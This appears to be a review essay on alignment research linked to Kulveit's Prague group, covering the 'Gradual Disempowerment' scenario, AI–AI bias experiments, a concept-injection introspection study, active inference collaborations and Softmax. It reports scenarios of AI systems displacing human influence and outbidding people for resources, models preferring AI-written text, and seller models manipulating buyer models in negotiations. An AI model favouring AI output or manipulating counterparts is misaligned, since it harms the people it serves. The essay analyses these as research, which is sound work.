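AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and freed people for more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

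Both kinds of human influence would then weaken. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work, and automated security forces won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

The systems might only partly keep each other in check. For instance, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would repair some of the economic damage, but citizens would then depend on the state without the state depending on them. AI companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

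In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have little say. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing although they have little influence within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities. This could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asked.

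Kulveit's cult example shows a gap in the argument. The paper calls a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. By that definition, a culture that taught its members to want whatever it gave them would be perfectly aligned. The paper acknowledges that culture shapes preferences, but says one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. It also calls for researchers to clarify what it means for a large system to serve individuals and to study how people relate to larger multi-agent systems. A theory of hierarchical agency would be an obvious contribution to that work, but the paper draws its arguments from economics, history and the study of cultural evolution.

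It says that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. The remedies it discusses include limits on AI, which it describes as likely stopgaps because countries that adopt them may fall behind, and AI delegates that would bargain for individual people. It also calls for better measurements, such as AI's share of GDP and the influence of AI systems on their users.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides measurements of the second kind from real conversations with language models. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of use and carried very little risk. Actual disempowerment was rarer than the potential for it. These figures concern individual users, so they can't show whether states or companies are coming to need people less.

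### Oil states and other objections

The closest historical parallel in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such a state has less need to listen to them, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. When Kulveit made this comparison in the interview, Filan replied that Norway has plenty of oil and seems fine, and that Australia is a democracy despite its "20 gigantic mines". Kulveit answered that countries may develop differently if they have decent institutions before they find the resources. He expected resources to correlate with weak democracy, and didn't think individual exceptions were strong evidence against this.

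His answer is somewhat hopeful, because today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI took over most work. But oil replaces only some of what a state gets from its people. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not need its citizens for either. Oil states are therefore weak evidence either way about the effects of full automation.

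*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made by both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating AI risks, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious objection because AI development depends on skilled workers, stable laws and long supply chains. If these deteriorate before AI can replace them, progress may stall and people may keep their bargaining power. Kasirzadeh's account seems more vulnerable, since it describes economic and political structures eroding, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe economies that grow and states that run efficiently as people lose control of them. But progress could also stall in their scenario if people stop training for jobs that AI is expected to take and experts run short before AI is ready.

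In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge disputes the idea that competition among many AI systems would destroy everything people value. He points out that human kindness evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated might develop similar values.

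However, Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for this, and people in the disempowerment scenario no longer have that power. AI systems could be kind to each other and still have no reason to be kind to people. He also notes that AI systems may be able to merge instead of trading, which would undermine the usual game theory of cooperation.

### Experiments on negotiation and AI preferences

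The group also studies how AI systems interact in practice. Kulveit described experiments in which language models negotiate on people's behalf or combine their preferences. In one, the models bargain over a car. If the seller's model insists that the buyer will regret missing an amazing deal, the buyer's model should not simply obey, even though developers train models to be helpful. The group wanted to know how to keep such negotiations free of manipulation and how the results change with more capable models.

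The group released *InterLab*, a toolkit for experiments of this kind. Kulveit hoped the experiments could also be used to test a theory of hierarchical agency, if the group managed to develop one. The group does not appear to have published results from its work on negotiation or on combining preferences.

The group has also studied whether AI systems favour each other's work. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit, adapted a method from research on discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. For each of 109 products, the researchers showed language models two advertisements, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked which product a client should choose. A similar test used the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and asked the model to pick one paper for a literature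 review. Each pair appeared in both orders. Human research assistants also compared such pairs without knowing who had written which text.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the version written by GPT-4.

| Who chose | Products | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
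| Research assistants | 30% | 65% |

The last row excludes cases in which the assistants had no preference, just as the other rows exclude models' invalid answers. Laurito and colleagues include the no-preference cases and report 28 and 60 percent.

For products, most models strongly preferred the AI-written text, which people tended to reject. For scientific papers, the gap between models and people was much smaller, and the researchers accept that GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts. The human preferences came from a small number of judgements by research assistants, not real customers. Some models also favoured whichever option came first, as GPT-4 did for about three quarters of the product pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this bias pulls the results towards 50 percent and would hide a preference for AI text rather than create one.

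In *AI–AI bias*, the version published in *PNAS*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) again found that models chose items presented by AI more often than people did. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a commentary, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) stressed that experts wrote most of the human texts. Online sellers often hire professionals to describe their products, and researchers work hard on their abstracts. The third set was plot summaries from Wikipedia.

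The models don't seem to favour their own texts over those of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) looked at which models' texts each model chose and found no detectable advantage for a model's own. The 2024 figures also suggest a shared taste. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 89 percent of the time, but chose its own over the human ones only 74 percent of the time.

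These results make one small part of the disempowerment argument concrete. If AI assistants did people's shopping, sellers who wrote their own advertisements would lose customers without anyone intending it. Laurito and colleagues describe the cost of having an AI write the text as a kind of tax on taking part in the market, which most sellers could presumably afford. The researchers also consider a worse case, in which AI-run businesses keep the best models to themselves and human sellers can't catch up.

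### A model that detects a planted concept

An experiment by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Douglas and Kulveit (2026) bears indirectly on the 2023 prediction about self-awareness. In *Latent Introspection*, they tested whether a language model can notice that somebody has tampered with its internal activity. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely available model with 32 billion parameters.

To plant the concept of cats, for example, the researchers subtracted the model's activity on a request to talk about anything from its activity on a request to talk about cats. They added the difference to the network's middle layers while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They had written the opening exchange in advance, so its wording could not reveal the answer. Any evidence had to come from the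 intermediate results the model had stored while processing the exchange.

With a plain question, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2 percent without a planted concept and 0.3 percent with one. Someone reading only its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8 percent without a planted concept and 39.9 percent with one. They also translated each layer's activity into a provisional answer. With a planted concept, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, before the last few layers sharply reduced it.

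The model could often identify the planted concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified programming 99.9 percent of the time and death 89 percent of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. Random noise of the same strength as a planted concept had almost no effect on its answers.

Other results are harder to interpret. Planting a concept also changed the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing, with the document that had helped Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore claim only that the model can report a specific kind of interference, not that it monitors its own thinking.

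They cite a finding by Macar and colleagues that is relevant to *Predictive Minds*, though they did not set out to test that paper's prediction. *Predictive Minds* predicts that a model's self-knowledge will grow as it sees the results of its actions. Macar and colleagues reported that models can't detect planted concepts after pre-training alone and gain the ability from later training. This fits the prediction, since a model often acts and receives feedback during later training. But the model also learns to answer questions in the role of an AI assistant, which might be enough to explain the change. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, where only one copy had written the model's replies.

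### Active inference in the applied work

None of this applied work uses the mathematics of active inference, which members of the group used in the 2024 papers on games and bounded agents. *Predictive Minds* uses the theory's vocabulary and cites its literature, but contains no equations. *Gradual Disempowerment*, the studies of AI–AI bias and *Latent Introspection* use neither the mathematics nor the vocabulary. The same is true of the negotiation experiments as Kulveit described them.

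## Joint authorship, citations and uptake since 2018

The Prague group's mathematical work on active inference dates from 2024, when Gavenčiak and Kulveit wrote *Free-Energy Equilibria* with six others, including the active inference researchers Da Costa and Heins. Hyland and colleagues presented the paper at an ICML workshop on human feedback for AI alignment. It appears to be the only paper on this subject since 2018 that researchers from both fields wrote together. It only just fits the subject, because its players never form a larger agent.

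### Papers with authors from both fields

Some of the team wrote together again in October 2024. In *Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), including Hyland and Karl Friston but not Kulveit, proposed a route to aligned AI in which an AI learns how other agents model the world. In active inference, an agent's model of the world contains its preferences, so an AI that inferred a person's model would also learn what she wants and could act to fulfil it. As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues sketch Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in mathematical form, with agents that act cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others.

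The proposal relies on the same mixing of beliefs and motivations that worried Kulveit in 2018. If a person strongly predicts her own failure, an AI that fulfilled her model's predictions might help her fail. The paper is about alignment between separate agents, so it does not count as a second joint paper on agents made of agents.

| Year | Joint papers on agents made of agents | Examples of other relevant work |
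|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | None known | Kulveit's 2018 post on subagents in the mind |
| 2021 | None known | Kaufmann and colleagues on two foragers |
| 2022 | None known | Heins, Klein and colleagues on spins |
| 2023 | None known | *Predictive Minds*, on language models |
| 2024 | Hyland and colleagues | Da Costa and colleagues on learning other agents' models |
| 2025 | None known | *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* |
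| 2026 | None known | Heins on schools of fish; Jørgensen and colleagues on collective agency |

The Prague members and their active inference co-authors do not appear to have published together since October 2024. Hyland has continued to work in both fields. He wrote the 2025 paper on social power with two other researchers and Mahault Albarracin of VERSES, a company that develops active inference software. They argue that a person's power depends partly on attracting the attention of people who can help her get what she wants.

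Other researchers now combine active inference with alignment or game theory without the Prague group's involvement. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes an AI system made of many active inference agents, in which preferences and safety constraints pass through a hierarchy of Markov blankets. This applies the idea of agents made of agents directly to AI safety, but the system keeps beliefs and preferences separate and writes them in ordinary language so that people can inspect them. Kulveit, by contrast, was drawn to active inference because it expresses both in the same way.

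*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues, 2026) takes up a theme of the October 2024 paper, that an agent should see things from another's point of view. None of its eight authors belongs to the Prague group. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), also outside the group, propose the Game-Theoretic Free Energy Principle in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*. They predict that an agent's influence does not simply keep rising or falling as its senses become more precise, and report confirming this in neural, biological and artificial systems.

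Joint authorship is a strict test of whether two fields are connected. Ngo took his definition of an agent from active inference and developed it with two researchers from the University of Chicago, so the table does not count one of the clearest cases of borrowing. The table does show that the direct collaboration produced its papers within a single year.

### Citations in both directions

Active inference researchers have cited *Free-Energy Equilibria* at least twice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cited it in a paper on strategic games in November 2024, a few months after the workshop. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* cites it and discusses the theory, but shares an author, Hyland, with *Free-Energy Equilibria*, so only the first citation shows that the work reached anyone outside the original team.

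Both papers cite the theory of games between bounded agents, the part of the Prague group's work closest to ordinary active inference. There is no clear sign that active inference studies of collectives cite Kulveit's writing on hierarchical agency or Ngo's on coalitions. The best-known of these studies appeared in 2021 and 2022, before that writing was published, so they could not have cited it.

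The best evidence in the other direction is the reference list of *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Ngo's paper with Lee and Kondor. Five of its more than 80 references are to general works on active inference, including Friston's 2010 overview of the free energy principle and a mathematical review of it. The list contains no active inference studies of groups and nothing by the Prague group.

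Lee, Kondor and Ngo describe earlier work on the mathematical foundations of agency as sparse and say the work closest to theirs is in mathematical economics. The spins studied by Heins, Klein and colleagues would have been a natural comparison, since they also form a group with a probability distribution that none of its members holds. Lee, Kondor and Ngo could then have asked whether a group that reaches its distribution through local interaction behaves like one that pools its members' distributions directly. Instead, they take the idea of an agent from active inference and most of their account of groups from economics and the study of opinion pooling.

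Alignment researchers could have found references to the studies of groups on their field's websites. *Free energy principle*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues among its references. The Alignment Forum entry of the same name adds that building hierarchies of collective intelligence can be seen as a proposed solution to alignment. At least one editor therefore knew the literature, but the entries don't show that anyone used it in research.

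By 30 April 2026, the citation database Scopus had recorded 31 citations of the study by Kaufmann and colleagues, or about six a year. It is unclear from the total how many came from alignment research. The total also excludes citations in blog posts, because Scopus covers only academic publications. Much of the alignment debate takes place in such posts, including Kulveit's 2018 model and Ngo's first sketch of coalitional agency.

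Kulveit has suggested why ideas might travel between the fields without citations. In 2024, he told Filan that alignment writers who describe language models as simulators or predictors had largely reinvented concepts from active inference under new names. He also said that many of the original active inference papers were "sort of horrible" in how they presented things, and recommended a textbook instead. He compared the state of the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when it was unclear which formulations were equivalent. Someone put off by the research papers would probably learn the theory from general works and cite those, much as Lee, Kondor and Ngo do. Their reference list is therefore weak evidence that they considered the studies of groups and found them unhelpful, since they may never have come across those studies.

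### Meetings between the fields

In October 2023, researchers met in Oxford to discuss alignment and active inference. In *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, Baltieri (2023), one of the speakers, distinguished two ways to connect the subjects. Researchers can use the free energy principle to ask what an agent is and where its goals come from. Or they can start from active inference, take the agent for granted, and ask how it deals with other agents or whether its goals can depart from the ones its designer gave it.

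Baltieri asked, among other things, whether parts that are not agents can combine into an agent. This differs slightly from Kulveit's problem, in which the parts are already agents. Baltieri suggested approaching such questions through the internal model principle, an older result from control theory. Under certain assumptions, a controller that keeps a system at its goal must contain a model of part of its environment. For example, a heating system that holds a house at exactly 20 degrees while the outside temperature rises and falls each day needs something inside it that follows the same daily cycle. Baltieri called the result a "mini" free energy principle. It is easier to check than the full principle, for which he listed six assumptions and conditions. But a heating system that contains such a model is hardly an agent in Kulveit's sense, so the result would give at most one requirement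 for agency.

The Oxford meeting does not appear to have had a successor. Another meeting, the Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer*, was held in Berkeley in September 2024. Ten people spent two and a half days trying to express active inference in category theory, which is well suited to studying parts and wholes. Their conversations ranged from toy models to governance and identity.

None of the workshop's ten participants came from the Prague group. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear paid for it and his colleague Adam Goldstein took part, and both later founded the company Softmax. The workshop thus connected active inference to a different group of people interested in alignment. It seems to have been held only once.

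Active inference researchers have regular meetings of their own. The Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced its sixth annual symposium for November. In it, a contributor also described designing a collective of "cognition actors" that all contribute to shared plans while their priorities compete. Ngo proposed auctions for much the same problem. People in the two fields still run into the same difficulties, but neither the Oxford nor the Berkeley meeting became a regular place to compare solutions.

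### The Equilibria Network and the automated firm

The Equilibria Network is a non-profit that studies collective intelligence and its relation to AI. It uses methods from complex systems research and hopes to find partial solutions to problems such as gradual disempowerment. In 2025, it proposed a research programme on what it calls the phylogeny of agents, after the family trees that biologists draw for species.

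The programme starts from the fact that different fields describe the same system as different kinds of agent. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which scent trails work like prices, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. The network treats these descriptions as versions of Dennett's intentional stance, each developed because it helped a field make certain predictions. It aims to trace how they developed and to work out which of them researchers can safely combine.

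Its main example is a company run entirely by AI systems. One can describe the company as a market of ideas and goods, as a predictive processing system or as a utility maximiser. The network argues that the company can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. It might obey every regulation and carry out its stated goals perfectly while driving its competitors into a dangerous race. It might also be so efficient that it has no reserves and collapses after a shock.

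These are real problems, but they do not obviously come from describing the company as different kinds of agent. A company that obeys the law but starts a race satisfies its regulator and harms the public. Researchers can state both facts with one description of the company, provided they also specify whose interests count. The example would be stronger if two descriptions predicted different behaviour, because researchers would then have a reason to prefer one.

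The network borrows little from active inference. Predictive processing is only one of several ways to describe the company, and the programme uses none of the mathematics. The same is true of a later paper from the network, Hallgren (2026), in *Procedural Alignment*, which proposes that AI systems should preserve people's ability to discover better values instead of pursuing a fixed set. Hallgren models this on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and other essential variables within safe limits. Homeostasis is a standard example in active inference, but Hallgren never mentions the theory.

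He does offer measurements, which the phylogeny programme lacks. He measures human agency by mutual information, roughly how much one can learn about an AI system's actions from what people told it to do. Awkwardly, if people say yes and no equally often, an AI that always does as they say and an AI that always does the opposite both score one bit.

Hallgren's measure of collective intelligence adds up the uncertainty about each member's view and subtracts the uncertainty about all the views together. Three institutions that always reach the same yes-or-no verdict get the highest possible score, two bits, if yes and no are equally likely. Three that judge independently score zero. Yet he warns elsewhere in the paper that a society is in danger when all its institutions converge on the same view. The measures are definite enough to criticise, but they would need correcting before anyone could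 use them to monitor a real institution.

### Softmax and organic alignment

Shear, who co-founded the streaming service Twitch, launched Softmax in San Francisco in March 2025 with Goldstein and David Bloomin. According to *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, the company began with ten people and planned to be both a research lab and a business. Its central idea is "organic alignment". Shear believes the same general principles govern how any group of learning agents becomes aligned, whether they are ants, colleagues or the cells of a body, and the company wants to apply them to humans and AI systems.

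The resemblance to active inference is clearest in Softmax's *Research that inspires us*, which says that one can model agents as having beliefs at many scales, including those of cells, organisms and tribes, and that a whole exists as a meaningful agent to the same degree as its parts. This is close to Kulveit's demand that no level be privileged. Softmax does not say whether a tribe really has beliefs or whether it is only useful to describe it that way. Critics and defenders of Markov blankets disagree about the same question.

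Besides active inference, Softmax draws on game theory, reinforcement learning and neural cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that learn to form patterns together. In *Alignment first, intelligence later*, Chris Lakin explains the company's approach through the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells and tissues pursue goals at several scales.

Softmax's *Scaling alignment* compares families and teams to buildings that people can put up by intuition, and a larger aligned system to a skyscraper, which needs calculation. The company says it is dedicated to finding a mathematical theory for such systems. So far it has mostly published essays. *Writing*, its list of essays and research, has eight entries dated from March 2025 to October 2026. One concerns teaching AI to "supercooperate", and two from October 2026 discuss trust in AI and the main approaches to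 alignment. Judging by the titles and descriptions, none of the entries presents the mathematical theory.

Such a theory would have to deal with Kulveit's example of the cult. Cells in a healthy body are very well aligned with the body, and many die when it no longer needs them. People would not want to belong to a company or a state on those terms. A theory that covers both cells and people therefore needs a way to tell a good team from one that sacrifices its members.

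### The estimate of five to ten researchers

The estimate of five to ten full-time researchers comes from *Aligning what?*, an entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The entry covers attempts to align things other than a single AI system, such as institutions that use AI, economies, cultures and the drives inside one AI. Besides Kulveit, Ngo, Shear and Softmax, it names two organisations, Full Stack Alignment and the AI Objectives Institute. It does not mention active inference, so probably fewer researchers work with that theory.

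The figure measures working time rather than the number of people. One paper in the entry, on cooperation and collective intelligence, has 14 authors, and Softmax alone started with ten staff, so the estimate must leave out much of what these people do. It also leaves out active inference researchers who study groups but do not consider their work alignment research. The review lists the Prague group's game theory under a different heading.

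By this estimate, the field depends on a few people, since the total would fall by 10 to 20 percent if one full-time researcher left. A single estimate is not enough to tell whether the field is growing.
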